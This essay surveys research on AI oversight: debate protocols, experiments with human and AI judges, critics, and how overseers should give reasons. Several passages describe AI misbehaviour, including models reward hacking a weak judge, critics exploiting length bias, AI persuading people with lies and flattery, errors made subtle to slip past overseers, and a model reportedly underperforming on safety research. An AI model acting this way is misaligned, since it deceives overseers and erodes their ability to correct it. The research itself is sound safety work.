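Alice could instead write out her case so completely that a human could check any part of it. Nobody would then have to search for the flaw through a chain of smaller disputes. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impossible, because the version of a computation that a human can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version that another AI can follow is short.

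### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what each side has to show:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach a question that a human can answer.

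In the example, Bob can give each of the 200 calculations a 99.5% probability of being correct without knowing which one is wrong. Two hundred chances of 0.5% add up to 100%, so his numbers are consistent with the plant being certainly unsafe. Alice must then find a wrong number, which she can't do reliably because she doesn't know where the error is either. If neither side can locate a flaw, Bob wins, so the default has changed from accepting the argument to rejecting it.

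Some correct arguments also fail under this protocol. Suppose all 200 calculations are right and Bob still says 99.5% for each. Alice would have to show that he is off by half a percentage point, which is far too fine a distinction for most human judgements. She therefore has to find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities change slightly. For example, a programmer might use overlapping tests, so that Bob can doubt each test a little and still conclude that the program probably works.

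An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she has a stable argument made of claims she can settle. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice even if her argument is unstable, and he needs only somewhat more computing power than she has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

These guarantees also assume that human answers to the final small questions are reliable, and that Alice settles on a strategy before Bob adapts to it. The main theorem in the paper's first version had an error because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects this by limiting changes in each claim's overall probability. Even the corrected theorem describes how ideal players would behave, and a language model in training may never get close to that behavior.

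The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what else debate needs to ensure that training rewards the right behaviour: a solution to obfuscated arguments, guarantees that the models explore enough strategies, and "good human input". Experiments with human judges mostly concern the last of these.

### When the AI contradicts the judge

Good input is hard to get from a judge who already has an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The judges marked each claim true or false, heard from either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds, and answered again. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy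 changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

In a debate, one AI always contradicts the judge's first answer and the other always supports it. A consultant does one or the other, depending on which side the researchers assigned. In 223 sessions, the consultant contradicted the judge:

| | Judges who were right at the end |
|---|---|
| The judge was wrong and the consultant right (83 sessions) | 74.7% |
| The judge was right and the consultant wrong (140 sessions) | 49.3% |

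Judges who had been right therefore gave up their answer about half the time. Let $r$ be the probability that the AI is right when it contradicts the judge. If she responded as these judges did, her final accuracy would be

$$0.747r + 0.493(1-r)$$

This is better than always keeping her first answer if $r$ is above 40%, and better than always switching if $r$ is below 66%. With an AI that is right in 90% of its disagreements, she would be right 72% of the time, compared with 90% if she always deferred. People would presumably follow an AI more often if they knew it was that good. But on these figures, hearing one side and then deciding helps only over a fairly narrow range of $r$.

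Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%). Sceptical judges showed no clear difference between the two protocols.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found people even easier to sway. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. On the last of the five, the AI always argued against the student's answer, and the student switched 79% of the time. Whether the AI argued for the truth (76%) or a falsehood (82%) made no significant difference. Accuracy on that question went from 51% to 47%.

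The experiment was close to a worst case, because the researchers chose a final question that the student felt unsure about and told the model to be as persuasive as possible, with permission to lie. Still, the students had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, and those who had just seen the AI get all four earlier questions wrong switched 61% of the time. Every student also had to type a reason for each revised answer, so the experiment can't show whether this made them more careful, but it clearly didn't make them hard to persuade.

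In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and used topics few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Roughly half of them started with a false general belief about their topic. Participants in the main debate condition chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident.

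The improvement is real but modest, since the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. The percentages fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Carro and colleagues got a larger improvement by combining several people's answers and giving confident people more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

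In all of these experiments, the AI argued for whichever side the researchers gave it. A real advisor is usually right, and its user knows that. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 192 people, who each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They then consulted a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time. On its own, the chatbot answered three of the four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

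People's final answers were 71% correct, against 75% for the chatbot's. Those who had read both arguments moved less towards the chatbot's answer. They did better on the questions it got wrong, but the difference in overall accuracy (73%, against 69% for the others) could have been due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues found much the same trade-off when they made people think before accepting advice.

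Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more hopeful result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had found that people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. In the same data, people who exchanged more than one round of messages about a factual question were less likely to get it right. Perhaps participants mostly answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. That strategy is sensible, but it no longer helps once the AI knows everything they know.

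### When the judge has no answer yet

Some of the best-known evidence for debate comes from judges who had little basis for a view of their own. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate made both human and AI judges more accurate. More persuasive debaters improved accuracy further, but more persuasive consultants reduced it. Debaters could win by quoting the passage, so part of the benefit probably came from giving judges evidence rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

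Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

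Assigning the consultant's side at random also makes consultancy easy to beat, because a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right only half the time. A judge who always agrees with a good AI that picks its own side is right nearly all the time, so debate is worth using only if it beats both consultancy and deference to the AI.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on assisted rating, compared human raters with an AI fact-checker at judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. The AI was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were correct 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human judgments for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

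The researchers then gave raters various kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. Raters saw the help while they were working, so the AI didn't contradict an answer they had already recorded.

- Search results and quotations, with no verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the AI had judged correctly. They did no harm on the others (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).
- Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made raters significantly worse where it was wrong.
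- Showing two opposing cases, as in a short debate, neither helped nor hurt. Raters may have ignored them.

The combined system reached 91.3% with quotations alone. These results support a warning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters given both the answer and a persuasive explanation might always defer.

With practice, the raters' unaided accuracy on the whole set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, averaged over individual ratings. Quotations then no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A company that tests its rating tool on beginners could therefore choose one that makes its experienced staff less accurate.

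### Critics, and judges who don't check

Researchers have mostly tested newer forms of critique with AI judges, which are cheaper than people and have no pride at stake. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five sets of models, compared with when the judge heard only from the solver, and made no difference for the other two. Where the critic helped, the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions fell by about 7 to 10 percentage points, without the judge rejecting many more right ones.

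The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two sets where it failed, the judges did much less checking of their own after seeing a critique, and took the critic's objection on trust. This would be a serious problem with human judges too, because they may feel less need to look for flaws when they see that a critic already has.

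A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement. So it may be enough to require the critic to name a flaw that the judge can check, without requiring the solver to reply, at least if the exchange isn't used to train the models.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, dropped the requirement that each AI defend its side. Two AIs that disagreed looked for the specific point where they differed, and either could concede. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time after these exchanges and 49.2% after ordinary debates. But the approach assumes that both AIs are honestly trying to find the answer. It again risks false confirmation, because a judge who sees two experts agree on a wrong answer has little reason to object.

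### What carries over from clinics and courts

The prompts that reduced unnecessary antibiotics worked in a setting where clinicians who departed from the guideline were nearly always wrong. An overseer whose AI knows more than she does might also be wrong in most of her disagreements with it. If so, asking her to justify each rejection of its advice seems sensible.

However, the two kinds of mistake may have very different consequences. Rejecting a good piece of code wastes some time, while accepting code with a hidden vulnerability could be disastrous. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI's work is bad, $B$ the loss from accepting bad work, $G$ the loss from rejecting good work and $c$ the cost of writing a reason for a rejection. She should reject the work when

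$$p > \frac{G+c}{B+G}$$

If $B = 20G$ and giving reasons takes no effort, she should reject anything that is more than 4.8% likely to be bad. If giving a reason is as much of a burden as wrongly rejecting good work ($c = G$), the threshold rises to 9.5%, which is still low. As with physicians, this assumes that she feels the full loss. Requiring reasons could therefore do little harm with a senior engineer who will have to live with the code, but a lot of harm with a hurried contractor.

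The AI can also learn which reasons persuade people, whereas a warfarin alert shows the same text however often physicians dismiss it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on mathematics problems while a weaker AI judge decided its reward. Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside the model kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers.

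But the critics also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, their critiques grew longer and they won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept critics from explaining complicated flaws properly. Human judges will have their own weaknesses. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most associated with success, and a model trained on human approval could readily learn to flatter.

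Overseers also need to find out when they were wrong. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues never told students the right answers, and the students then trusted an AI equally whether it had misled them four times or been right four times.

Oversight is easier to study than medicine or bail in one respect, though, because an AI developer can control the cases. The developer can plant errors in the work that overseers review, tell them afterwards what they missed, and send the same work to different people under different rules. A hospital can't mix invented patients with a known disease into a ward, and a court can't both jail and release the same defendant. Planting errors gives overseers the feedback that Jones's students needed and lets the developer measure how often they are right to override, but only if the planted errors resemble the ones that matter.

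### Overrides as training data

A developer can feed an overseer's decisions straight back into the model. Suppose that the model earns a reward of 1 whenever she accepts its answer, and that she accepts different kinds of answer at these rates:

| | Accepted when rejecting is free | Accepted when she must explain each rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 95% | 97.5% |
| Subtle errors | 90% | 95% |
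| Obvious errors | 10% | 10% |

Even in the first column, training will quickly reduce obvious errors, but the model gains almost as much by making them subtle (0.90) as by correcting them (0.95). The second column assumes that requiring reasons halves the rejections she finds hard to explain and leaves the easy ones unchanged. The difference in reward between a right answer and a subtle error then falls from 0.05 to 0.025, which halves the incentive to avoid subtle errors. The log would still look better, because it would show fewer rejections and a good reason for nearly all of them.

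Written reasons could make up for this if they taught the model what it had done wrong, but they also reveal what the overseer notices. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* warns that an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task". The paper proposes that every important decision come with a condition that would have reversed it. An overseer might write, "Rejected because it crashes on an empty file; I would accept it if that test passed." Somebody else can then run the test. The AI would follow the same rule when reporting what it did. Either party could make up a condition, but unlike a reason such as "looks wrong", it could be checked and found false.

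Recchia and colleagues tested a modest use of overseers' records. They showed a language model each participant's conversation with the chatbot, asked it to imitate that person's way of questioning, and tested it on 72 new questions. They had offered a bonus to anyone whose example raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 85%. Nobody earned it, though one participant came close with 84.9%, a score that the best of 192 attempts could easily reach by luck. The model had only one conversation to imitate in each test, and training on thousands might work better.

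A developer who trains a model on overrides should keep some audited decisions out of the training data. Otherwise, if the model's acceptance rate rises, nobody could tell whether its work has improved or it has learned what its overseers miss.

### Who should have to give reasons

A rule that requires reasons only from the overseer, and only when she rejects the AI's work, would help if overseers rejected too much. But the judges facing consultants gave up a right answer about half the time, and stuck to a wrong one about a quarter of the time. A company that still wants this rule should probably limit it to cases where the AI's record is excellent and a wrong acceptance would do little damage.

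If only the AI has to give reasons, the overseer doesn't have to write any, but the AI can always produce some, so the rule has to specify what kind. Quotations that a rater can look up, or a named flaw that a judge can test, have done better than general arguments for a verdict. The rule also needs a default for when the support is inadequate. Prover-estimator debate rejects a claim that its prover can't support, and an overseer could similarly reject code whose author can't supply adequate tests, though this would mean losing some good code.

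An AI's objections need different treatment from its claims about its own work. If training penalises a model whenever an overseer dismisses its objection, the model may learn to stop objecting openly without becoming more willing to do the task. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without voicing an objection, which is a reason to be careful about penalising open dissent. A developer can still filter out weak objections to save the overseer time, but it should keep them in the log and not base the reward on whether the overseer agreed.

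If both sides must give reasons, the AI may have an unfair advantage, because it can write them with almost no effort. Word limits would help a little. It may be better to give the overseer a second AI that looks for the best reasons for her view, so that she only has to say what she thinks. In Rahman's debates, one of the two AIs always defended the judge's first answer, and judges with mainstream views abandoned far fewer right answers. This protection is weaker if both AIs are copies of one model with the same blind spots.

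The last option is to ask for reasons on a random sample of all decisions, including the ones where she agreed with the AI. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 pieces of work. She accepts 9,600, of which 192 are bad, and rejects 400, of which 100 were good. Here is what a careful reviewer could find if the overseer writes 400 explanations under each rule:

| | Wrong rejections found | Wrong acceptances found |
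|---|---|---|
| Reasons for every rejection | 100 | 0 |
| Reasons for a random 4% of all decisions | about 4 | about 8 |

The random sample catches far fewer mistakes, but it lets the company estimate how many she makes. From 8 bad pieces among 384 sampled acceptances, the company can estimate that she has approved between 100 and 400 bad pieces in total. The other rule would provide no such estimate. The sample also doesn't push her towards either answer, since she has the same 4% chance of having to explain herself whatever she decides.

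A company could split the 400 explanations evenly between rejections and acceptances to catch more wrong rejections, but she would then have to explain half of her rejections and only 2% of her acceptances, which would bring back most of the pressure to accept. The company could avoid this by having someone else review the extra rejections without asking her for anything. That reviewer would need more time or better tools than she had, or he would approve the same 192 pieces of bad work.
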